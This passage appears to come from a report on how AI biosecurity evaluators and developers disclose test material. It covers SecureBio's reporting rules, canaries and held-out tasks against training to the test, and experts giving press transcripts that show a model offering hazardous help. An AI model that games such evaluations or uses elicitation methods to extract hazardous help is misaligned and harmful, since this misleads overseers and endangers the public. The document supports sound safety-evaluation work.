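An outside tester can correct a company's account only if the tester controls its own report. SecureBio follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that it helped to develop. It chooses its own methods and lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but developers may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It has published its own reports on pre-release models, including GPT-5.5, so that readers need not rely on the developer's summary.

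When SecureBio runs a closed test for a developer, it does not share the solutions. It reports only overall scores, so the developer can't identify particular questions and train the model to answer them differently. It also keeps some tasks from everyone outside the organisation and checks whether models perform differently on them. Every test contains a *canary*, a distinctive string of characters that helps people find leaked copies.

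These rules protect the test well, but a developer may learn that its model did badly without learning where. SecureBio decides whether something is hazardous partly by checking whether it appears among the refusal prompts that SecureBio wrote for BioTIER. It may also consult academics, civil society and governments, which is a sensible check because a mistake in BioTIER could otherwise lead SecureBio to publish something dangerous or withhold something harmless.

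### Transcripts in the press

Experts can also bypass companies and testers. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported on chatbot transcripts that biosecurity experts had given it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a transcript that shows how to get hazardous help from a particular model belongs in the private tier, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

An expert may have good reason to go to a newspaper if a company ignores a private warning. A real conversation with a model also helps the public understand a danger better than a percentage does. But journalists may struggle to judge which details are hazardous, and even a story that omits them all can direct attackers to a model or a subject.

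A transcript is also limited evidence. It shows that a model gave a certain answer to a person who knew what to ask, but indicates little about how often the model does so, whether the answer would work, or whether a novice could have found it with a search engine. A newspaper could offer a form of attestation by having independent specialists read the full transcript and publishing their judgement of its accuracy and danger.

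Companies can make such disclosures less necessary by giving outsiders a private way to report problems and by acting on the reports. Some offer *bug bounties*, or payments for reporting weaknesses, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks. A bounty gives the developer a chance to act before a weakness becomes public, though it will not satisfy an expert who thinks the public has a right to know.

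The table shows how developers and testers usually handle each kind of material, and who would do it differently.

| Artefact | Usual release | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Approved parties can use closed sets; the public gets a general description | WMDP's designers published most of theirs; the Frontier Model Forum and McCaslin and colleagues want at least one redacted example from every test |
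| Answers | Owners of closed tests withhold them, sometimes even from the developer | WMDP's designers published theirs; Bricman would publish hashed answers |
| Grading rules | A short description of who or what did the grading | McCaslin and colleagues want a summary of the rules and an example of the instructions to an automated grader, redacted if necessary |
| Elicitation methods | A brief list of techniques, with details for trusted parties at most | Many experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted want developers to publish them; Shevlane and colleagues urge caution about techniques that were hard to find |
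| Transcripts | Testers keep them or show them to the developer | The experts who gave transcripts to the *New York Times* |
| Specially trained models | Developers keep those with dangerous abilities | Researchers who want to repeat the experiments, though many can use models with harmless hidden skills instead |
| Scores | Developers publish overall results | Reed and colleagues want margins of error and human baselines too; the Frontier Model Forum would withhold results that reveal an exploitable weakness |
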